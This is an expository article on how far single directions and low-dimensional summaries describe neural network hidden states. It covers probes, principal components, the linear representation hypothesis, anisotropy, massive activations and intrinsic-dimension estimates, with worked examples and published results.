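# Low-dimensional structure in neural network hidden states: how much a single direction captures

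## Hidden states, directions and five meanings of "capture"

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps, and the intermediate steps produce long lists of numbers called hidden states. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, produces one list for every word or part of a word at every step, which comes to many millions of numbers for a page of text. That is too much for anyone to take in, so much research looks for ways to summarize hidden states. The smallest possible summary is a single direction, an axis through the space of hidden states along which each state has one position.

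Researchers have reported directions of this kind for whether a statement is true, whether a chatbot will refuse a request, how closely it keeps to its usual assistant character, and what extra training changed. They usually say that one direction "captures" each of these. The word can mean at least five things, and a direction can pass the test for one meaning and fail the test for another.

### What a hidden state is

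A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a perceptron part, which works on each position by itself.

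A transformer layer computes something from its input vector and adds the result to that vector. The output of each layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token.

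In most studies, a hidden state is the residual stream at one layer for one token. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) labels each state with its layer and token. A sentence of 20 tokens in a model with 96 layers has nearly two thousand hidden states, so anyone who reports a direction has picked a layer and a token position to look at. Each state holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

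There are two reasons to study directions rather than individual numbers. The older one is that although some neurons match a concept, many have no clear meaning alone. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, contrasts the view that each neuron stands for one concept with the view that every concept is spread over many neurons. The second reason is that the residual stream has no special set of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model behaves exactly as before if every vector in the stream is rotated and all the matrices that read from or write to it are rotated to match. This changes every individual entry, so no entry has special status, whereas a direction rotates along with everything else.

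### From a vector to one number

Suppose a hidden state h has n entries. A direction v is a vector of the same size whose length is 1. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

The dot product h · v is one number, the position of the hidden state h along the unit vector v. Multiplying v by this number gives the projection, (h · v)v, which is the part of h that lies along v. The remainder, h − (h · v)v, is perpendicular to v.

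To compare two vectors without regard to their lengths, divide the dot product by both lengths, where the length of a is ‖a‖ = √(a · a). The result is the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is much larger than expected by chance, and a cosine near 0 is only weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts separate.

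The next few quantities describe a whole collection of states. Let μ be their average. The covariance matrix C is the average, over the collection, of

(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

which is an n-by-n grid. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry (how widely that entry spreads around its average), and the other cells record how pairs of entries vary together. The variance along any direction v is vᵀCv. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction for which this number is largest. It solves Cv = λv with the largest possible λ, and λ is then the variance along it. PC2 is the best direction among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on down. The explained variance of PC1 is its share of the total:

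λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Nothing in that calculation involves a concept. It needs only the states. To find a direction for, say, French as against English, a researcher has to bring labels, and there are two common ways to use them. A linear probe gives each state a score

s(h) = w · h + b

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until high scores go with French and low scores with English. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. The other way involves no training at all. Average the French states, average the English states, and subtract:

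d = μ₊ − μ₋

This is the difference of means. Divide w or d by its length and either one is a direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect a single direction to mean anything. It grew out of work on word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained an older type of network to predict words, then examined the vector it had learned for each one. The step from "apples" to "apple" was roughly the same as the step from "cars" to "car", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". They tested this pattern on 8,000 grammatical questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing b − a + c and choosing the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result. Their best vectors answered 39.6% correctly,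 compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing, but the constant step still failed on most of the questions.

Later scores depended heavily on the test questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one.

From words the idea spread to the inner layers of networks. In 2016 Alain and Bengio showed that linear classifiers could pick out features such as cats or dogs more and more easily in the deeper layers of vision models, a step that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, place between word vectors and today's work on language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, then gave the hypothesis its current form. Each feature i has a direction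 Wᵢ, and a hidden state is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each multiplied by its strength xᵢ:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

In an example from Mackey and colleagues, the state for "Paris" might contain some "France", some "capital city", some "art" and no "baseball". A state can have more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks work this way because most of their computation consists of linear functions, so information in linear form is the easiest for later layers to use. Use of the phrase grew quickly, from two new papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025, by Lee and colleagues' count.

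*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. Smith thought the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, and later wrote that the essay should have been bolder and called the strong form wrong. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong form, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. However, Mackey and colleagues split the hidden states of three language models into a roughly linear part and a curved part, and found most of the interpretable content in the linear part. Together, the evidence suggests that many features are directions, but not all.

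The word "linear" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who helped develop the 2022 formulation, acknowledges that it conflated the idea that each feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features add and scale like vectors. He considers adding and scaling the more fundamental property. A two-dimensional feature could still have that property, and a probe for one fixed property within the feature's plane would still find a direction. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that the underlying feature has only one dimension.

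The weak form's problem is that nothing can refute it. If someone shows that a concept has no direction, a defender can reply that the claim covers only some concepts and this isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim must name one model, one place in the model, one feature and one set of data. A network that learned the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones in its hidden states were right 62–75% of the time, while the same kind of probe trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%. The hidden states contained the information about the board, but on directions that the black and white labels did not match.

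### Five claims behind one word

"One direction captures X" can mean several things, even when the model, layer, feature and data are fixed. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three senses of "linear representation" in earlier work: the vector differences between matched pairs of words point in roughly the same direction, a probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change it. For studies that report a single direction, we need a slightly different division, into five meanings.

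The variance claim is that one direction accounts for most of the variance in a set of states. A small share of variance for PC1 refutes it, as does a large share that shrinks on new inputs. The claim need not involve the property X, so a researcher who names a dominant PC1 after X still has to show that the two are related.

The reading claim is that a state's position along the direction reveals X. The usual measure is held-out AUC, which is the probability that a random example with X scores higher than a random example without it, on data not used for fitting. An AUC near 0.5, the chance level, refutes the claim. A high AUC can also mislead, because the probe may have picked up something correlated with X. Park and colleagues warn that if French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. Testing on data where language and gender are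 balanced can detect this, and a score that collapses there also refutes the claim.

The removal claim is that X depends on the direction v. A probe cannot settle this, because a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. Testing the claim requires directional ablation, which replaces h with h − (h · v)v while the model runs. If X persists, the claim is false. If X disappears, but removing a random direction has the same effect, the experiment doesn't show that v in particular matters.

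The addition claim is that replacing h with h + αv, for some strength α, makes X appear where it was absent. Researchers call this kind of control steering. The claim fails if no strength produces X, or if X appears only at strengths that ruin the text.

The last meaning is stability, the claim that the same direction works in other contexts or other models. Researchers can test this across contexts by fitting a direction in one and applying it unchanged in another. If it fails there but a newly fitted direction succeeds, X has a direction in both contexts, but not the same one. Comparing two models is harder. Their states may differ in size, and even when they don't, there is no reason to expect their coordinates to match, because the residual stream can be rotated freely. The cosine between directions from two separately trained models is therefore meaningless without a map from one space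 to the other.

Even within a single model, a direction can satisfy the addition meaning of "capture" without satisfying the stability meaning. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a 7-billion-parameter chat model with vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same target behaviour, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so none of them was the only direction for that behaviour.

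There is, though, a mathematical argument that reading and adding are at bottom the same thing. In the last layer, the probability of a next word is proportional to e raised to the power h · γ, where γ is the output vector of that word. The log of the odds between "queen" and "king" is therefore

h · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

so the difference between the two output vectors is a ready-made probe for female against male. The vector one should *add* to change the sex of the word, and leave its language and everything else alone, is in general a different one. Park and colleagues prove that the two coincide if one replaces the ordinary dot product with an adjusted one, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. In practice they use aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b, with the covariance of the output vectors taken over the whole vocabulary.

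Lee and colleagues point out that this elegant result is narrow. The proof applies only to the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. It also requires matched pairs such as king and queen, and many concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, have no counterpart. Most of the interesting reports come from the middle layers, where researchers have to test each claim separately.

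### An example with two coordinates

The smallest case in which the claims separate has hidden states with just two entries. Let the first depend on the length of a text, 5 for long and −5 for short. This is the nuisance coordinate, since nobody is asking about length. Let the second record the language, 1 for French and −1 for English. This is the label coordinate. There are four possible states, equally common:

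- long French (5, 1) and short French (−5, 1)
- long English (5, −1) and short English (−5, −1)

Both coordinates average zero. The nuisance coordinate has variance 25, the label coordinate has variance 1, and they are uncorrelated, so PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and holds 25/26 of the variance, or 96%. The French texts sit at 5 and −5 along PC1, and so do the English texts, so keeping only PC1 would lose the language completely. Cosine similarity doesn't group the states by language either. Long French and long English have a cosine of 24/26, or 0.92, while the two French states have a cosine of −0.92.

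A linear probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 separates the languages, giving a score of 1 for both French states and −1 for both English ones. The difference of means gives the same direction, since (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2). Both methods use what separates the labels, so the size of the spread in length doesn't affect the result here.

To illustrate the removal and addition claims, the example also needs a rule for the rest of the model. Here, the rest of the model produces a French word when the second entry is above zero and an English word otherwise.

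| | Nuisance direction (1, 0) | Label direction (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 96% | 4% |
| AUC for French | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output after removing it | unchanged | English for every text |
| Output after adding 2 along it | unchanged | French for every text |

In this model, the direction with 4% of the variance scores highest on reading, removal and addition. These three measures can give different results. If the later layers did not use the second entry, the probe would work as well as before, but removing or adding the direction would not change the output.

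Or suppose each state has a third entry that repeats the second, so that long French becomes (5, 1, 1), and the output depends on the sum of the second and third entries. The direction (0, 1, 0) still reads the language perfectly, and adding 3 along it turns English into French. But removing it leaves the output unchanged, because the third entry still holds a copy. The difference of means does better here, since it points halfway between the two copies and removing it erases both. Many directions can therefore read a property equally well even if only one of them erases the property when removed.

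In an equally simple example, the direction is necessary but not always sufficient. The hidden state again has two entries, and the model produces French only if the text is both French and long. Removing the label direction stops the model from ever producing French. Adding 2 along that direction makes it produce French for long English texts, but it still produces English for short ones, which are half the inputs.

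The 96% depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If we multiply the label coordinate by 10 in every state and divide the weight that later layers give it by 10, the outputs stay the same, but the variances become 25 and 100, and PC1 becomes the label direction, with 80% of the variance. The difference of means grows from (0, 2) to (0, 20) but still points the same way. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that ranking directions by variance requires a way to measure lengths and angles, while taking a difference of means does not. How much this matters in a real transformer depends on the part of the network. The residual stream can't be rescaled this way at every point without changing the outputs, because most models rescale each state by its ordinary length before a layer uses it. Mackey and colleagues argue that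 ordinary length is therefore not an arbitrary choice there.

Stability can fail when the sample is unbalanced. Suppose a researcher collects eight texts, and three of the four French ones are long while three of the four English ones are short. The average French state is now (2.5, 1) and the average English state is (−2.5, −1). The difference of means is (5, 2), which has a cosine of only 0.37 with the true label direction. Used as a classifier with its cut-off at zero, it sorts six of the eight texts correctly, so it could be mistaken for a moderately good language direction. On a balanced set of texts it gets only half of them right, because it mostly measures length.

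## How much of the variation lies along one direction

In the example with two coordinates, the direction with 96% of the variance carried no information about language. Variance is still worth measuring by itself, because a direction that accounts for most of the differences between hidden states gives a very short description of them. In published results, two directions hold 98% of the variance in some language models, while in others of similar size it takes thousands to reach the same share. Part of this gap reflects real differences between models, and part comes from how researchers count dimensions. Some of the most striking "one direction" results come from a large average state or a handful of extreme tokens.

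### Counting dimensions

Suppose the variances along five principal components are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 16. The first component (PC1) explains 8/16, or 50%, of the variance. Researchers often also count how many components it takes to reach some threshold of explained variance. Here the first three components explain 87.5% and the first four explain about 94%, so it takes four to reach 90%.

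The participation ratio needs no threshold:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If k of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, this gives exactly k. For the five variances above it gives 256/86, or 2.98.

The effective rank starts from each component's share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λₙ), and measures how evenly the shares spread out:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

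effective rank = eᴴ

H is the entropy of the shares. In the example, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, so H is 1.30 and the effective rank is 3.67.

So the same five numbers have a "dimension" of 2.98, 3.67 or 4. The participation ratio is lowest because squaring gives more weight to the large variances. The gap can be much larger when a spectrum has a long tail. If PC1 holds 90% of the variance and 1,000 other directions share the remaining 10% equally, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is 2.8, but it takes 901 components to reach 99%. All of these numbers are correct, but they describe only the chosen collection of states, whether that is every token in some ordinary text or, as in studies of chatbot personas, one average state per character.

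The same name can also refer to different calculations. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, applies the participation formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, and this gives 4.25 for the example.

All these measures are global and linear: they describe how far the whole collection extends along straight axes. Intrinsic dimension is a local question. It asks how many coordinates you would need to move around among nearby states, even if the surface they lie on bends. The TwoNN method, short for "two nearest neighbours", estimates it from distances. For each state, let r₁ be the distance to the nearest other state, r₂ the distance to the second nearest, and ρ the ratio r₂/r₁. In k dimensions the number of states within a distance r grows roughly as rᵏ, so when k is large the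 second neighbour is only slightly farther away than the first. If the states are about equally dense in each small neighbourhood, ln ρ averages 1/k. The estimate from N states, in the form used by Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, is therefore

k = N / (ln ρ₁ + ln ρ₂ + … + ln ρ_N)

On a line, half of the ratios are above 2. In 20 dimensions, half are above 1.035.

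A local estimate of dimension can be lower or higher than a global one. States spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but two principal components each hold 50% of their variance. In Hadfield's example of 1,000 points in a plane, TwoNN gives 1.94 and his global measure gives 1.51, which in a plane means that PC1 holds about 93% of the variance. You could truthfully describe these points either as two-dimensional or as varying almost entirely along one direction.

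### A large mean can pass for a single direction

Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average state μ. This step, called centring, is easy to skip, because software will happily decompose the raw states instead. The raw version ranks directions by average squared distance from zero, and the average squared length of a state is

‖μ‖² + total variance

If the mean is long, its direction wins, however little the states vary along it.

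For example, suppose the states vary in 25 perpendicular directions with variance 1 in each, and their mean has length 10 along one of them. The average squared length is 125, of which 101 lies along the mean. Without centring, one direction therefore seems to explain 81% of the total, and the participation ratio is 1.5. Subtracting the mean first reduces the largest share to 4% and raises the participation ratio to 25.

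Cosine similarity has the same weakness. The average dot product of two unrelated states is ‖μ‖², so if the states have similar lengths, their typical cosine is about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + total variance)

This is 0.8 in the example. A high average cosine therefore shows that the mean is large compared with the variation around it, but does not show how many directions the variation lies along.

In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, Wang (2026) trained an experimental language model with 130 million parameters and only one layer. The model keeps a single state of 2,496 numbers and updates it at every token. The mean of that state hardly depends on the text, and means from eight different batches had an average cosine of 0.988. But the states varied around the mean in many directions. It took 1,131 components to reach 90% of the variance and 2,099 to reach 99%, and the participation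 ratio was 398.

Wang reports that the mean has a length of about 107 and a typical state has a length of about 132, and gives the ratio as 58%. But 107/132 is 81%. The variation around the mean has a typical size of about 77, which is 58% of 132, so Wang may have given the ratio for the variation instead of the mean. The 81% figure also agrees with another of Wang's measurements. States far apart in a text had a cosine of about 0.65, which is roughly 0.81 squared, as the formula above predicts. After Wang subtracted each text's mean, the cosine between states 256 tokens apart fell to about zero.

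So about 65% of the average squared length lies along one direction. When the same states are centred, PC1 holds only about 2.5% of the variance, since the total variance is about 40 times the variance along PC1. The mean direction does seem to have a function. When Wang passed it through the model's output layer, the most likely tokens were the comma and words like "and" and "the", which are a sensible default guess for English text. Wang did not test how removing the mean affects the model's predictions, so how much the model depends on it is unknown.

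Mamba models are a more extreme case. These language models read one token at a time and update a running state with each one. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, compared the final states of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model for unrelated sentences about cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets. The average cosine similarity between pairs of states was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. It was 0.9992 on a standard set of 1,500 sentence pairs.

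Wagh and Singh describe this as a collapse, and one of their tests supports that description. A probe trained on these states to judge whether sentences were grammatical gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. However, another probe on the same kind of state was 79% accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive, where guessing would get about half right. This result comes from one training run, but a probe probably couldn't achieve it if the states held no information about the sentence. Tiny differences around a huge mean can be enough for a classifier if they are consistent.

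### Anisotropy with few dimensions or many

Hidden states are called anisotropic when they point in similar directions. Ethayarajh reported anisotropy in the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in 2019. Two years later, Biś and colleagues argued that much of it was a shift shared by all the vectors, since subtracting the mean made them spread more evenly. Anisotropy can also be present before the first layer, in the vectors that represent the input tokens. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) compared these vectors across six models and found about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model.

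The broadest recent measurements come from Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They ran 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages, through 21 models from five families. For each model they picked the layer where the languages seemed to share their representation most. There, the average cosine of random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. They also counted the components needed for 98% of the variance:

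| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but one needs more than a thousand times as many components as the other. So finding that hidden states lie in a narrow cone is not evidence that they are low-dimensional. The number of components can also change with training, even when the model's design stays the same. When developers trained BLOOM-560M further to follow instructions, the number at its peak layer fell from 20 to 2.

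Even in the two-component models, a low-dimensional summary can omit important information. Holmström and colleagues also trained probes to tell which of the ten languages a state came from. At the layers where the languages seemed most mixed, a probe given only the leading components did no better than chance, while a probe given only the remaining components was right 96–99% of the time. This is the same effect as in the French and English example, on a realistic scale. One published measure of how far languages share a representation keeps only the leading components, so in these models it discards the information that identifies the language.

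Holmström and colleagues found no sign that anisotropy harms the models themselves. The two model families that best transferred skills learned in English to other languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic.

### A few extreme tokens can create PC1

Centring removes the mean, but not everything that makes one direction look dominant. Timkey and van Schijndel found in 2021 that certain coordinates in GPT-2 take far larger values than the others. If such a coordinate is about equally large for every token, centring removes the effect. Centring doesn't remove massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates for only a few tokens, usually including the first token of the text. These can exceed ordinary values by a factor of a thousand or more.

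A single extreme state can make PC1 account for most of the variance. Suppose 999 of 1,000 states have length 1 and are spread evenly over 100 directions, and the last has length 100. The last state moves the average by only 0.1, so subtracting the average hardly changes that state. After centring, PC1 points along it and accounts for 91% of the variance. Without that state, PC1 accounts for about 1%.

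Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version for uncentred states. Let M be the squared length of the extreme state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and write c for M/R. Let α be the share of R that lies along the extreme state's direction. Then the top direction accounts for at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

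of the total squared length. The proof is short. The top direction must do at least as well as any other candidate, and the extreme state's own direction already collects M + αR out of M + R. In the example c is about 10 and α is 0.01, so the bound is 91% again.

The theorem helps explain compression valleys, a pattern earlier researchers had noticed in which the entropy of hidden states drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers near the output. They had also noticed attention sinks, where the first token receives a large share of the attention in many layers even when it means nothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models and found that both patterns set in when the length of the first token's state vector suddenly grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. From layer to layer, changes in that length and changes in entropy had a correlation of about −0.9.

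They also tested the cause directly by cancelling what the first layer's perceptron adds to the first token in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. That token's state then stayed within twice the length of the others, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. This is convincing evidence for the cause of the entropy drop. The link to attention sinks is looser, because in some models the sinks remained after the compression was gone.

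A single giant state, such as the first token's, can produce the whole drop in entropy while all the other states stay as varied as before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that middle layers compress information into a few directions, and that this is why classifiers often work best on states from those layers, but they included the first token when they computed the entropy. Finding out whether the states of ordinary words have lost dimensions requires measuring again without the extreme tokens.

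Later work followed massive activations through the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early steps create them, the residual stream carries them along, and a few late steps add nearly opposite values that cancel them. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 64 such steps, the fourth creates them and the 62nd removes them. The perceptron part responsible behaves approximately like this:

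output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here h is the incoming state after rescaling, and the direction s is nearly the same for every affected coordinate. A state that lines up with s makes all of these coordinates large at once and in fixed proportions, so the giant states all point the same way.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, saw the same stability in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first token's state jumped in length at one early layer, then kept nearly the same direction through the middle layers and across inputs from quite different tasks. The strongest direction in such a layer is thus nearly fixed for a given model, and a large component along it mostly indicates that the state belongs to the first token. Shi and colleagues also weakened the effect by masking some of the coordinates that feed into attention. When they did this in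 a version of the model trained to follow instructions, scores on five benchmarks rose by less than one percentage point each. Massive activations may also explain the two-component result for Qwen3 in the table above.

A model can do without a direction that dominates the variance of a whole layer. Sun and colleagues changed how networks rescale their states before each step, and could suppress massive activations while the attention sinks stayed. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. So the two usually appear together because of common design choices.

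The extreme token doesn't fully explain these spectra either. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) centred the states and compared prompts at the same layer of the same model. The spread of variance across components began to shift about two to three layers before an attention sink formed. Adding this information to a forecast based on current attention raised its average precision from 0.857 to 0.913, out of a maximum of 1. A single giant activation doesn't explain the shift well, because in Qwen3 the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 both in the ten prompts that formed sinks at layer 3 and in the forty that formed them at layer 7. The forecast was less reliable on some sets of prompts than on others, so these results are stronger evidence of a broader change in the states than of a reliable way to predict sinks.

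### Block structure in image networks

Researchers had found a dominant PC1 in image classifiers a few years earlier. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith compared the layers of a network using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Two layers score as similar on CKA if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. In very wide or very deep networks, long runs of consecutive layers had almost identical representations by this measure. Each run formed a bright square on a chart of all pairs of layers, so the pattern is called block structure.

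CKA gives more weight to components with more variance, and within the block PC1 held a large share of the variance and changed little from layer to layer. Two layers could therefore score as nearly identical even if everything outside PC1 was different, so the high scores don't show that these layers did little. When the researchers removed PC1, most of the block structure disappeared.

In a follow-up the next year, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, the same three researchers traced PC1 to a small group of images that had unusually strong activations and shared some simple property, such as background colour. Networks trained from different random starting weights could have different dominant images, so PC1 reflected a real property of the data but was specific to one network. As with massive activations, a few inputs determined a measure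 that appeared to describe the whole layer.

### Local estimates of about twenty dimensions

TwoNN largely avoids both problems. Adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the distances between them, so the mean has no effect, and a single extreme state contributes only one ratio out of thousands.

Mabrok applied TwoNN to six language models with states of 768 to 2,048 numbers, using about 1,800 states per layer from Wikipedia text. In every model, the estimated dimension rose towards the middle layers and fell towards the output. The peaks ranged only from 19.2 in the smallest GPT-2 to 22.1 in Pythia-1B, or 1–3% of the available dimensions. A second nearest-neighbour method gave peaks of 23 to 30.

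Mabrok takes this as support for the idea that hidden states lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. The estimates are consistent with that idea but don't establish it. Hadfield reports that TwoNN tends to underestimate the dimension of artificial data whose true dimension is known, and 1,800 points are very few for a 20-dimensional space, so some of the agreement between the six models could come from the method and the sample size. Even if the estimates are right, 20 fixed directions might not be enough to rebuild the states, because the 20 local directions can differ from one region to the next.

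The local dimension of a set of hidden states can be much smaller than its global dimension. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, recorded final-layer states while two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning. The local dimension was about 20 to 25 for every subject in both models. Reaching 95% of the variance, a measure of global dimension, took 501 components for mathematics in both models. For law, it took 501 in the smaller model and 274 in the larger. The repeated 501 looks like a ceiling in the calculation, so the true number may be higher in those cases.

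The local estimate of intrinsic dimension has at least one practical use. In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it layer by layer in models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. They gave the layers with higher estimates fewer but larger experts, keeping total compute about the same. Compared with the best design that treated all layers alike, this raised average scores on nine benchmarks from 51.4% to 52.0% in a 3.4-billion-parameter model and from 56.0% to 56.9% in an 8-billion-parameter one. They used only which layers had higher estimates, so the result doesn't depend on whether the true number is 20 or 40.

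### Low rank in a model's outputs

Some claims about low-dimensional structure concern a model's outputs instead of its hidden states. The logit of token t, meaning the model's score for it as the next token, is

w_t · h + b_t

where h is the final hidden state after rescaling, and w_t and b_t are fixed for each token. Make a table with one row for each context and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The rank of this table is the number of independent rows needed to build all the others by adding and scaling. If h has n entries, the rank can't exceed n + 1. A model with 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens must therefore produce a table whose rank is at most about 3% of its width. That follows from the design, and it holds even if the hidden states use all 4,096 dimensions equally.

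Even if the table's rank is well below n, the hidden states may still vary in many directions orthogonal to all the vectors w_t. Earlier layers may also have used directions that no longer matter at the output, such as those of massive activations that the last layers cancel.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty studied a larger table in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), where each row is a prompt and the columns cover the logits along many possible continuations. They found that this table has low approximate rank in a range of models. The width of the hidden state doesn't limit the rank in the same simple way here, because the model processes each continuation together with the prompt through all its layers. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's logits for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. These results are evidence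 of simple structure in how a model behaves across prompts, but because they don't rely on access to hidden states, they can't identify a direction inside the network or show that only one matters.

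## What simplified models predict: one direction, several or many

Several simplified models explain exactly why training would put a property on one direction and how many directions to expect, which measured spectra don't, but only under assumptions that are false of real networks. Some predict one direction, some predict a few, and one allows far more directions than a hidden state has entries. Below, d is the number of entries in a hidden state or an input, and n is the number of states or training examples.

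### One signal direction in noise

In the spiked covariance model, which Johnstone introduced in 2001, states vary equally in all directions except one. The variance is 1 everywhere, plus an extra λ along a unit vector v, so the covariance matrix is

I + λvvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, explain this as a signal on a line plus noise of equal strength in every direction.

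With unlimited data, PC1 is v, however small λ is. With n states it may not be. Write γ for d/n. When d and n are both large, PC1 carries information about v only if λ exceeds √γ, and then its squared cosine with v is about

(1 − γ/λ²) / (1 + γ/λ)

Below that threshold PC1 is almost perpendicular to v, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) points out.

The threshold comes from what principal component analysis does to pure noise. It picks the direction in which the sample happens to vary most, and a high-dimensional space offers a great many directions to pick from. With 1,024 states of 4,096 entries each, γ is 4, and the largest variance in a sample of pure noise is about (1 + √γ)² = 9, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. A signal has to beat that. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) derives the condition by splitting up the sample covariance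 and tracking the accidental correlations between signal and noise. These inflate the variance along PC1 from the true value of 1 + λ to

(1 + λ)(1 + γ/λ)

which equals (1 + √γ)² exactly when λ = √γ. At that point the signal sinks into the noise. For γ = 4 the formulas give:

| Extra variance λ | True variance along v | Sample variance along PC1 | Cosine of PC1 with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
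| 4 | 5 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 17 | 21 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 101 | 105 | 0.98 |

At λ = 4, the states vary five times as much along v as along any other direction, but the cosine between PC1 and v is only 0.61. If two researchers each collected 1,024 states, the cosine between their first components would be about 0.38. To reach a cosine of 0.9 with v, each would need about 5,700 states. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) treats these formulas as the standard benchmark because they show the method failing on data that meet all its assumptions.

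This problem affects directions that hold little of the variance, as a concept's direction often does. In 4,096 dimensions, v holds only about 0.1% of the total variance at λ = 4. A PC1 that holds half of the total variance avoids the problem, because its λ is about 4,096 and the cosine is then above 0.999.

Real networks violate the assumption that noise is equal in all directions. The first token's hidden state is very large, and the eigenvalue spectrum has a long tail, so a spike (an eigenvalue that stands clear of the rest) is evidence of some structure, but not necessarily the structure a researcher is looking for. Hidden states from the same text also resemble each other, so 1,024 of them contain less information than 1,024 independent ones.

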